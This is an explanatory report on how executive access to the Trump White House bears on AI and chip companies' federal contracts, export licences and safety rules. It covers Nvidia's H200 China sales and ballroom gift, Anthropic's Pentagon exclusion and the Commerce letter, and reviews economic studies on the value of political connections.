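# How Executive Access to the White House Affects AI Companies' Federal Contracts and Export Licences

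## What can the White House decide for an AI company?

AI developers and the companies that make their chips depend on the US government, which buys their products, can block their foreign sales and sets safety rules. During President Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, their chief executives have taken many of these matters directly to the president, his staff and his cabinet secretaries. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, won permission to sell some of them to China. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost its place as a supplier to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War). It is hard to establish whether contact with the White House, or the lack of it, caused such outcomes, partly because different people hold the formal power to decide in each case.

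### Access, lobbying, donations and office

Access means direct contact between a company's leaders and the president, White House staff or cabinet officials, while lobbying is done by representatives the company pays to argue its case. Lobbyists must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, but a chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying need not, so a call to the president may leave no public record.

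Donations are distinct from access, but the two often go together, and either can lead to the other. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said after a closed-door interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the administration had asked the company to help pay for a new White House ballroom. Nvidia gave $25 million, according to Anews' *Nvidia CEO faces 11 hours of closed-door questioning by lawmakers* (2026).

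Holding office differs from all of these because an official takes part in government and doesn't need to petition it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, spent months of 2025 inside the White House pushing for cuts in federal spending (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). After he left, he was a company leader with access, though that access was rather poor for a while.

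xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier developers: they train the most capable general-purpose models. A safety-focused developer is one that accepts commercial costs to limit how people build or use its models. This is a matter of degree, and conduct is a better guide to it than mission statements. The limits often take the form of usage restrictions, terms in a contract or policy that forbid certain uses. Their opposite is an "all lawful uses" clause, under which the government may use a model for anything the law permits.

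### Contracts

A federal contract binds the government when a contracting officer signs it. Contracting officers are civil servants or military officers with written authority to commit public money. Neither the president nor a cabinet secretary normally picks the winner of a competition for a contract. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes open competition the default. The agency publishes what it needs and how it will judge the bids, any qualified firm may compete, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.

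An agency may make a sole-source award without full competition if, for example, only one firm can meet the need or delay would do serious harm. Its officials must justify the choice in writing, and more senior officials must approve large awards. Only the head of the agency, such as a cabinet secretary, can decide that the public interest requires an award without full competition, and he or she must tell Congress 30 days before making it.

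Technology companies often deal with the Pentagon through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Officials use these agreements mostly for prototypes. They should still hold a competition where practicable, but they have much more freedom to negotiate terms. If a prototype from a competitive award succeeds, they can give the same firm the production work without another competition.

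Senior officials have more influence before and after an award than during it. Beforehand, a secretary decides what the department will buy and on what terms. If the department insists on an "all lawful uses" clause, a developer with stricter usage restrictions drops out before anyone scores a bid. Afterwards, the government can end almost any contract for its own convenience, as long as it pays the supplier's costs. Trump threatened to do this to Musk's companies when the two men fell out publicly in the summer of 2025, but the Pentagon still gave xAI a new contract that July. Albon reported that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each received one worth up to $200 million. Those figures are ceilings, so the firms may have received different amounts of work, but the award showed no sign of Trump's quarrel with Musk.

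A cabinet secretary has the most personal authority over excluding a company from contracts, which takes far fewer people than awarding one. In ordinary debarment, which covers matters like fraud or persistent bad performance, a designated official notifies the firm, hears its reply and can then bar it from federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. A supply chain risk designation, by contrast, is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using its products in covered work. Two laws provide for it. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), the defence secretary or the head of a military service decides, and the risk must by definition involve an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives heads of agencies across the government a comparable power. The Pentagon used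 both laws against Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Export licences

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer or country, usually with conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. The procedure still follows *Executive Order 12981*, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995. Commerce makes the final decision, but the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and disagreements among the departments can go through a series of increasingly senior committees.

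| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First processing | Commerce checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | Each department recommends approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote at assistant-secretary level | 11 days after an appeal |
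| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the cabinet secretaries | 11 days after an appeal |
| President | The president alone | No limit |

Officials must resolve an application or send it to the president within 90 days, but the clock stops for several reasons, including background checks on the buyer and delays that Commerce and the applicant agree on. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, put processing times at their highest in more than 30 years.

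Only a dissenting department, not the applicant, can appeal a decision to the next level, so a chip company's case formally reaches the president only if one part of the government objects to another's decision. But nothing in the order prevents a chief executive from talking to the commerce secretary, who makes the final determination at the lowest level and chairs the board near the top. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as codified in the U.S. Code, Congress asked for consistency with Clinton's order only in a non-binding "sense of Congress", and a president can rewrite the order by signing a new one.

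Commerce also has room to act alone on licence conditions. Reviewing departments often agree to a sale only if the exporter accepts limits on it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes seven licences from which, according to Pentagon officials, BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed. The officials found out by chance, while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven and said that they were redundant or irrelevant to the sale. It also said that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions on its own, so the practice began before Trump returned to office and did not result from his meetings with chief executives since then.

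The most consequential choice is the policy for reviewing licence applications, which is set before anyone applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional case, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale on its merits and may still refuse. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips no more powerful than it from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China will not delay American orders, that they will not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since firms seldom apply when denial is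 almost certain.

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS issued a rule five weeks later that implemented the announcement, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The bureau did not have to ask for public comment, because the 2018 act exempts such rules. A president can largely secure a particular licensing outcome without intervening in an individual application.

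Officials can also leave a rule on the books and decline to apply it. In June 2026, the regulation still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, according to eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026). That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Companies headquartered in Macau, or in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, still need a licence wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

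### Safety rules

Congress has given no agency a general power to approve AI models before release. The White House instead has weaker tools, plus some strong ones that Congress designed for other purposes.

Executive orders are the quickest White House decisions to make and to undo. In his first month back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Trump issued his own order on 2 June 2026. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing.

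The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so outsiders cannot inspect the threshold. The order also bars treating its framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

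Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic anyway. His letter of 12 June barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence, on pain of criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, traces the letter to another US company, which had warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown doubts the letter's legal basis, because Commerce had long told industry that remote use of software is not an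 export, and a bill then before Congress would have granted the power that Lutnick assumed he had. He withdrew the requirement on 30 June. By then it had in effect produced a safety agreement with a single company. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on releases of future models, The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

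The White House can also seek voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Breaking such a promise is not illegal, but it would disappoint people who also control contracts and licences, and executives presumably know this.

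Lasting, general rules require legislation, which the president can propose, lobby for or veto but cannot enact. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily suspended certain state AI laws. The administration can also challenge state laws in court, as it did when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026, in a separate briefing on the June order).

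### Why Nvidia belongs in the account

Nvidia sells OpenAI and Anthropic the computing power they need to train and run frontier models, rather than competing with them. Whether a developer in Beijing can buy it too depends on an export licence. Exports also affect American developers because every chip sold abroad comes out of a limited supply, which is why the January rule includes conditions about American orders. The chips at issue, from least to most capable, are the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit earlier limits on sales to China; the H200; and the Blackwell family.

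The other reason is that evidence is available. Most conversations between executives and presidents stay private, but members of two House committees questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026. By Meeks's account, Huang told them that Trump first wanted half of the proceeds from H200 sales to China and that Nvidia bargained him down to 25%. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang also said that Nvidia's general counsel handled liaison with government bodies, which is a little hard to reconcile with a chief executive bargaining with the president. These accounts should be read with caution because the committee's summary was written by a Republican majority hostile to Huang, Meeks is a critic of the administration, and the transcript was still unpublished when CBS News' *After evasive House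 hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* compared his answers with his earlier statements.

A president can also help in ways that no procurement or licensing rule covers. Huang resigned in mid-November over a relationship with a former executive of a company under investigation for diverting chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated him after Trump intervened and said that US officials saw no security risk in him.

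### Four explanations

If a chief executive meets the president and a favourable decision follows, at least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things.

1. Access changed the decision. The executive told the president something, or asked for something, and the president acted differently as a result. If so, policy should turn after the meeting and against the previous advice of officials, and similar companies without a hearing should do worse.
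2. Access followed from the company's importance. A president will see the head of one of the world's most valuable companies and will also hesitate to damage it. If so, equally important companies should do about as well without the meetings.
3. Access and decision both followed from shared policy views. An administration that already wants light regulation or more chip exports invites people who agree with it. The decision should then match what officials were saying before anyone met. Trump's revocation of Biden's order fits this well, since it came too early for much of the later contact to have mattered.
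4. The company's terms decided the matter. It offered a share of revenue or a safety undertaking, or it refused a clause that the government wanted. A company on bad terms with the White House should then succeed once it accepts the conditions, and a friendly one should fail if it does not.

The June letter to Anthropic shows how entangled access and terms can be. The government had already blacklisted the company that year, yet it lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had given undertakings. That makes the terms look decisive. But The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick was holding regular calls with Anthropic officials throughout, so the company also had plenty of access, much of it a result of the government's own action. Access and terms will be the hardest pair to separate in any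 of these cases, because companies often learn the terms in meetings and try to improve them there.

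## What happens to firms after White House meetings?

Economists have long tried to measure what companies gain from political ties, mostly in industries unrelated to AI. They usually infer the ties from donations, lobbying or shared board seats. In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang (2017) measured access more directly by counting meetings.

### Matching visitors to share prices

The Obama administration chose to publish logs of who visited the White House, whom they saw and when. Brown and Huang searched the 2009 to 2015 logs for top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US firms. They required the first name, surname and middle initial to match. Where several people shared a name, they checked who else had attended and what the official worked on, since someone visiting an economic adviser is more likely to be a chief executive than a pastor with the same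 name. They excluded gatherings of more than 50 people, which left 2,286 meetings. David Cote of Honeywell had the most, with 30.

The method misses some access. The White House left a few sensitive meetings and purely personal guests out of the logs, and no visitor log records a phone call. The method also counts a courtesy visit the same as a negotiation.

Brown and Huang then calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the wider market's movement does not explain. If a share rises 3% while the market rises 2%, the abnormal return is 1%. They added up the daily abnormal returns from ten trading days before each visit to forty days after it. The 51-day total averaged 0.865%. It was about 1.7% for meetings with the president and 1.9% for meetings with his highest-paid aides, but only 0.5% for meetings with other officials, which is statistically indistinguishable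 from zero.

Brown and Huang (2020) kept their conclusions when they published the work in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, but the headline numbers were smaller. The right-hand column below comes from their own summary of the published article.

| | 2017 working paper | 2020 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 2,286 | 2,401 |
| Period around each meeting | 51 days | 12 days |
| Average abnormal return | 0.865% | 0.38% |
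| The same for a firm worth $10 billion | $86.5 million | $38 million |
| Relative loss after the 2016 election | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

The shorter period explains much of the difference in returns, and it is probably the better choice. In the working paper, the gain was 0.42% over 21 days, 0.87% over 51 and 1.19% over 71, or roughly 0.02% a day in each case. If the meetings had moved share prices, most of the gain should have come soon after investors heard about them. A steady climb looks more like companies having a few good months. The published figure is about 0.03% a day, so somewhat more of the gain falls close to the meeting.

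The journal version also has a better test of what investors believed. The White House released the logs about three months late, on dates that the visiting companies did not choose. These companies' shares rose around the releases, especially when the media had not already covered the visit. Investors evidently thought the meetings had value, though they may have been wrong.

Other researchers have since applied the method to European commissioners in Brussels, who must publish their meetings within two weeks. *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels* covers 1,410 meetings with 273 American and European firms.

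### Where would $86.5 million come from?

To test whether firms win more government contracts after White House visits, Brown and Huang matched each visiting firm with a non-visiting firm that seemed about equally likely to visit, given its size, industry, donations, lobbying and previous contracts. Between the year before the visit and the year after, the visitors' federal contracts rose by 0.404% of sales while those of the matched firms fell by 0.342%, a difference of 0.746% of sales.

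For the average visiting firm, with sales of $37.9 billion, that gap means about $282 million in extra contracts. At a typical profit margin of 12%, those contracts would yield $34 million in profit, or 0.0945% of the firm's market value. The same percentage of the $10 billion company's market value is just over $9 million, about 11% of the $86.5 million.

The $9 million estimate may be too high. Almost half of the gap comes from the matched firms losing business, and the visiting firms' own increase is too small to distinguish from chance. Counting only that increase would cut the figure to about $5 million. If some of the matched firms lost contracts to the visiting firms, the comparison counts those contracts twice. However, two-thirds of the gap came from contracts awarded without full competition. Officials have the most freedom to choose who gets these contracts, so this is where one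 would expect to find favours.

About $77 million remains unexplained. Contract profit in later years could account for some of it, but the extra $9 million would have to recur for nine years, even before discounting, to account for the whole gain. A company can also benefit from easier terms on a contract it already holds, such as a later deadline, and the value of new awards would not include that benefit.

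Regulators may also have gone easier on the visitors. Brown and Huang tested this by counting positive and negative words in news about regulation, so a report of a settled inquiry could count as good news. The visitors' balance of good news over bad rose by about four articles per 100 visits relative to the matched firms. But this was mainly because the matched firms' balance got worse while the visitors' hardly changed, and it's not obvious why another firm's meeting would have caused that.

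A third possibility is that executives learn something useful about government policy. Companies tend to invest less when they cannot tell what the government will do. When policy uncertainty rose, firms whose executives had visited the White House cut investment less than matched firms did. For a typical rise, the difference was 0.13% of assets in a quarter, against average quarterly investment of 1.5%. If information explains this difference, a company can benefit from access without receiving any favour. *Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025) reviews research on other benefits of political ties, including cheaper debt, bailouts and weaker enforcement.

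The remaining explanation is that the meetings did not cause all of the gain. When Brown and Huang compared visitors with their own industries instead of the whole market, the 51-day return fell to 0.53%, or $53 million for the $10 billion company. Some of the original figure therefore belonged to industries that were doing well. (An executive who wins a policy that helps the whole industry would disappear from this comparison too, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one.)

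### Who gets a meeting, and when

Companies with access are unusual to begin with. In a given year, about 11% of the firms in the sample sent an executive to the White House, but those firms made up 40% of the sample's market value. They also spent more on lobbying, sold more to the government and gave more to Obama's campaigns than the other firms. Matching can account for differences that researchers can measure, but not for a new product that only the company's managers know about or an official's private view that a certain company matters.

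Timing also makes it hard to tell what a meeting achieved. An executive may ask for a meeting when the company has good news coming, or the White House may invite a company because it is doing well. Google executives met White House and Federal Trade Commission officials in 2012, after a commission document had recommended suing the company. According to ProMarket, the commission later closed its investigation after Google had agreed to change some of its business practices, so the concessions may have mattered more than the meetings.

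Companies whose visits were cancelled had already passed whatever selection there was, so if their shares did not move after the cancellation, the meeting itself probably mattered for companies that attended. Brown and Huang found no significant return around cancelled visits, but they had only 24 of them. The estimated return over 51 days was 0.46%, with a margin of error from roughly −2% to +3%. That range includes both zero and the 0.865% return for visits that went ahead, so we can conclude very little from the result. They acknowledge the lack of statistical power.

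Their other test used Trump's victory in 2016, which most investors did not expect and no company could time. In the three trading days after the election, shares in firms whose executives had visited Obama's White House returned 1.3 percentage points less than shares in other firms in their industries. The gap was 0.8 points after the researchers controlled for donations, lobbying, contracts and other characteristics. Prediction markets had given Hillary Clinton about an 80% chance of winning, so the 0.8-point gap implies that investors valued continued Democratic rule at about 1% of these firms' worth.

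This is much stronger evidence than the cancelled visits, but it doesn't prove that the meetings helped. A company might have visited Obama's White House because his policies suited it, and it would then lose from a Trump victory even if its meetings had achieved nothing. In the published version, the loss fell mainly on firms that had given more to Obama than to his opponent. That could be because Obama rewarded his friends or because his donors liked his policies.

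Close elections come closer to an experiment, because companies tied to a narrow winner should otherwise resemble companies tied to the loser. Do, Lee and Nguyen studied close races for state governor in *Political Connections and Firm Value* and found that firms whose directors had social ties to the winner gained 3.89% in value. These firms also won significantly more state contracts than firms with ties to the loser. In close races for Congress, donors to the winners became about 2% more likely to receive a federal contract.

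*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines the 1994 election, when control of both houses of Congress switched parties. Companies with board members tied to the winning party gained a lot of federal contracts, while those tied to the losing party lost contracts. Companies seldom replace a whole board because of an election, so the result is hard to attribute to timing. However, neither study measured meetings, and a director who once worked with a governor may help in ways that a visiting chief executive cannot.

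Defence contracts are closer to the Anthropic case. Agca and Igan (2023) studied an unexpected surge in military spending and found that firms that lobbied received contracts about a third larger than firms that did not. The extra money went mainly to firms with limited ability to support the Pentagon's efforts efficiently, and it did so when contracts received less scrutiny. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that the best suppliers also happen to lobby, but Agca and Igan say their data cannot establish cause.

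### Ties to Cheney and ties to Geithner

Personal ties to very powerful people sometimes appear to be worth nothing. In *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) identified companies linked to Dick Cheney through corporate boards and tracked their share prices when his power, or his chance of using it, changed. They examined his heart attacks, his selection as George W. Bush's running mate (he had been running the search), and shifts in the probability of a Bush victory and of war in Iraq. The heart attacks are a particularly good test because companies cannot plan around them. In all four tests, they estimated the value of a tie at zero, precisely enough to rule out a large effect.

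Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The value of connections in turbulent times*, found almost the opposite. On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury secretary. Geithner had been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and his published diary showed which financial executives he had met. Shares in firms connected to him rose about 6% relative to those of other financial firms after one full trading day and about 12% after ten. They fell relative to those of other financial firms in January, when his tax problems threatened the nomination.

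The paper found no such gain for firms tied to four other Treasury secretaries. It attributes the difference to the crisis, since officials who must act quickly with few rules will call people they already know. The Treasury had just received authority to spend $700 billion rescuing the financial system, and few outsiders understood how it chose which banks to help.

The size of the Geithner effect is now in some doubt. The calculation depends on predicting what each share would have done without the news:

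abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market, so a share with a β of 1.4 tends to rise 1.4% when the market rises 1%. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) calculated an average β of 1.43 for the connected firms and 0.83 for the other financial firms. When the market rose 6.5% on 24 November, that difference alone would have put the connected firms almost 4 percentage points ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues did adjust for each firm's β, but when the market moves that much, even a small error in the adjustment greatly distorts the result.

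Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu therefore compared the connected firms with a weighted mix of other shares that had tracked them closely before the news. When the mix included only financial firms, they still found a significant gain for firms whose executives had met Geithner, though it was 38% smaller than in a simple comparison of averages. When they drew on all listed companies, the effect almost disappeared. The wider pool matches the connected firms' β slightly better, but it may account less well for events specific to banking, such as the government's rescue of Citigroup that same weekend. It is hard to tell which pool is right, but the 12% figure is probably too high, and the true effect could be zero.

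*Bayesian Propensity Score-Augmented Latent Factor Models for Causal Inference* (2026) reanalyses the same data because firms likely to have ties to Geithner may share unmeasured exposures. Such exposures could also affect Brown and Huang's results, although the visits they studied fell on many different dates over seven years, so unusual days in the market matter less.

### Tariff exemptions and Trump's second term

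Tariff exemptions are the nearest equivalent to export licences in this research, because officials rule on individual applications with considerable discretion. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines requests for relief from the tariffs that Trump placed on Chinese goods from 2018. Officials approved 14.6% of 7,015 applications. Jones, who covered the research for the *Guardian*, reported approval rates of about 18.5% for companies that were significant donors to Republicans and 11.2% for significant donors to Democrats.

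The penalty for Democratic donors suggests that donations did more than give firms a chance to explain their case. If that were all they did, giving to Democrats should have made no difference. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers note that applications meeting the official criteria also did better. These findings concern donations, so they do not establish that a meeting would have had the same effect.

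The evidence is thinner for Trump's second term, and nobody can repeat Brown and Huang's work without published visitor logs. Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, found that five days after the 2024 election, shares in companies with Republican-leaning chief executives had outperformed those in companies with Democratic-leaning ones by 3.5 points. But the new administration had not yet taken office, so this measures what investors expected of it. Republican chief executives may also tend to run the kinds of company that Republican policy favours anyway.

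*New York Times* reporters identified 346 large donors to Trump's causes since the election and found that at least 197 of them, or 57%, had benefited from his actions or belonged to industries that had (discussed in Common Dreams, 2025). A big tax or regulatory change benefits whole industries, including companies that gave nothing, so without the same count for those companies, there is no way to know whether 57% is high.

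### From the S&P 1500 to a few AI companies

An average over thousands of meetings does not show the effect of any single one. If the visits were independent, Brown and Huang's figures imply that the 51-day return after a single visit typically differed from the average by about 12 percentage points. For the $10 billion company, that is a difference of $1.2 billion, compared with an average gain of $86.5 million. A researcher would need about 1,600 visits to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The chief executives of the frontier developers have made far fewer, and most of their companies lack the long record of share prices that the method requires.

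A matched comparison also needs similar companies without access, and there are hardly any, because the leaders of the main AI developers all deal with senior officials at least some of the time. These developers also compete for the same work, so a contract that moves from one to another changes both sides of the comparison.

The percentages also can't simply be scaled up to very large companies. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.865% would be $8.65 billion per visit, which is hard to believe of a routine meeting. Do and colleagues found that ties were worth more to smaller firms and to those that depended on outside finance, which might fit a young developer raising money better than Nvidia.

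The averages could still understate the effect for AI companies. Many of the visits in the logs were presumably routine, whereas a chip company may go to the White House about a single licensing policy that governs billions of dollars in sales. Officials deciding such questions have few precedents and a lot of discretion, much like the Treasury in 2008. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about why firms benefited from knowing Geithner, connections to officials should be worth more to an AI company than to most of the firms in Brown and Huang's sample.

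## How do company leaders gain access to the White House?

A chief executive with excellent access may not talk to the president very often. Jensen Huang testified under oath on 1 December 2026 that Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were his two main contacts in the administration, and that he spoke to Trump a handful of times a year. David Cote of Honeywell, the most frequent visitor in the Obama-era logs, went to the White House about four times a year. But Huang spoke to the president himself, generally by phone and alone, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026).

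Huang also said that he routinely deletes his messages and couldn't recall whether he had deleted any that he exchanged with Trump. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or roughly one every three minutes. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's legal team received White House ‘guidance’ before Congressional testimony* reports that a White House lawyer wrote to Huang's attorneys beforehand. The lawyer said that Trump would not try to keep his conversations with Huang confidential, but that he relied on Huang to consider national security and foreign policy before disclosing anything. The testimony is therefore a better source on who spoke to whom than on what they said.

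### Political donations

Donations often accompany access, as they did under Obama. In Trump's second term, AI companies' first gift was usually to his inauguration. Meta, Amazon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, each promised $1 million in December 2024. Huang gave the same amount, according to RadarOnline's *Jensen Huang Mocked by Critics* (2026), though a celebrity news site is a weak source for this. If rivals all give the same sum, it can't explain why one of them does better afterwards. Giving might still be a condition of access, but that would show only in how a company that refused to pay was treated.

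Elon Musk spent far more, over $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but that did not prevent their falling-out the next summer.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump and can accept donations of any size. It is the largest known gift from a leader of OpenAI. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* cites a Federal Election Commission filing and puts the gift at almost a quarter of what the committee raised between July and late December. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that three donors supplied more than half of the money. The Brennan Center, which counts the giving of Brockman and his wife Anna together, found that 96% of the committee's funds came from people or companies that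 gave at least $1 million. The committee therefore depends on a very small group of donors that includes Brockman.

Three months later Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all lobbied for this, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. A White House adviser had also proposed the idea several times before Trump accepted it. The order helps any developer that dislikes state regulation, regardless of what its leaders gave, so the gift is not needed to explain why Trump signed it.

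### The ballroom gift

In October 2025 workers demolished the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom. Trump said it would cost $300 million, and private donors were to pay for it. That month someone from the White House contacted Nvidia. The caller named no sum but suggested that the company consider what other donors had given, according to Minval Politika's *Трамп хотел от Nvidia половину выручки, но Хуанг сбил цену*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Nvidia's board approved $25 million. The company gave the money through the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit, and asked to remain anonymous, IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) reports.

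Accounts differ on who requested the donation. The Standard's *Nvidia's Huang said Trump solicited donation for ballroom* quoted Congressman Gregory Meeks as saying, on the evening of the interview, that Trump had asked personally. The transcript does not support this claim. Huang told the committees that he didn't know who had asked, but said of Trump that "it wasn't him", and added that as far as he knew it wasn't Lutnick either. According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), NBC News later identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside the government, but relied on one anonymous source. The report is plausible because the White House's pledge form listed O'Rourke as its main contact.

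Huang publicly acknowledged Nvidia's gift to the White House ballroom project on 28 October. He told reporters that he was "delighted to be part of it" and spoke of contributing "in a small way", but gave no figure, according to Newsmax's *Nvidia's Huang 'Delighted' to Back White House Ballroom Project* (2025). The amount became public a year later, when the *Washington Post* obtained an internal list of 67 donations totalling $333 million. Nvidia had given $25 million, tying with Apple, the Adelson family and the satellite television billionaire Charles Ergen as the largest donor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*.

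Nvidia pledged the ballroom money in October 2025 and Huang had confirmed it by the 28th, so Trump's H200 announcement on 8 December came about six to ten weeks after the pledge. Some reports put the gap at one month and others at two. When Meeks pressed Huang on the sequence, Huang replied that the gift and the announcement were unrelated, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*. At a Senate hearing two days later, he said that Nvidia had given the money for "the United States ballroom" and not for Trump's, Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO* reports.

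The dates show that the White House asked for money while Nvidia needed a decision from it. On 31 October, Huang told reporters that sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China were up to Trump, so he knew who would decide. A company in that position can't easily refuse. It might give to win a favour, or only to avoid offending someone who could hurt it, and the timing would be the same either way.

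It is unclear whether the gift changed the H200 decision. The administration had already let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20 in the summer, before the gift, so policy was already becoming more favourable to Nvidia. Trump also agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, when they met at the end of October, and by 21 November Bloomberg was reporting that officials were considering H200 sales. Either the truce or the earlier trend could account for the approval. Nvidia also did not get especially good terms, since the government's share of its revenue rose from 15% on the H20 to 25% on the H200.

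The size of the gift is also weak evidence of what Nvidia expected. Novaknown notes that Huang had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion. If half of that were profit, a $25 million gift would pay for itself by raising the chance of one year's access by 0.1 percentage points. A company could therefore rationally give the money even if it thought the gift would almost certainly make no difference. In practice, Chinese restrictions kept H200 sales very small.

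In the cases that Hindustan Times' *Trump White House ballroom donor list revealed* takes from the *Post*, the other donors' gifts often came after the government's decision. A subsidiary of the mortgage company Rocket committed $10 million three weeks after a regulator approved an acquisition, and the software company ServiceNow committed $5 million a month after announcing an agreement with the government. Ergen gave $25 million in two parts after regulators had dropped an investigation of his company, EchoStar, but before they approved its sale of some licences. A gift made after a decision can't have caused it unless someone had promised the money in advance, but the gift could be meant as thanks or to influence a later decision.

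Microsoft gave $10 million and Cisco gave $5 million, and neither gift has an obvious link to a favour. The *Post* found that companies with federal contracts, or their leaders, supplied about half of the total, but most very large American companies sell something to the government. The *Post* reported no proof that any donation had led to a favour.

### Pledges, trips and the president's goals

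An executive can also offer the president something to announce. On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, he appeared at the White House with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. They announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Musk, who was then working for the administration and in a legal fight with OpenAI, said publicly that the partners did not have the money. Musk's donations and government role did not stop a rival from winning the president's endorsement.

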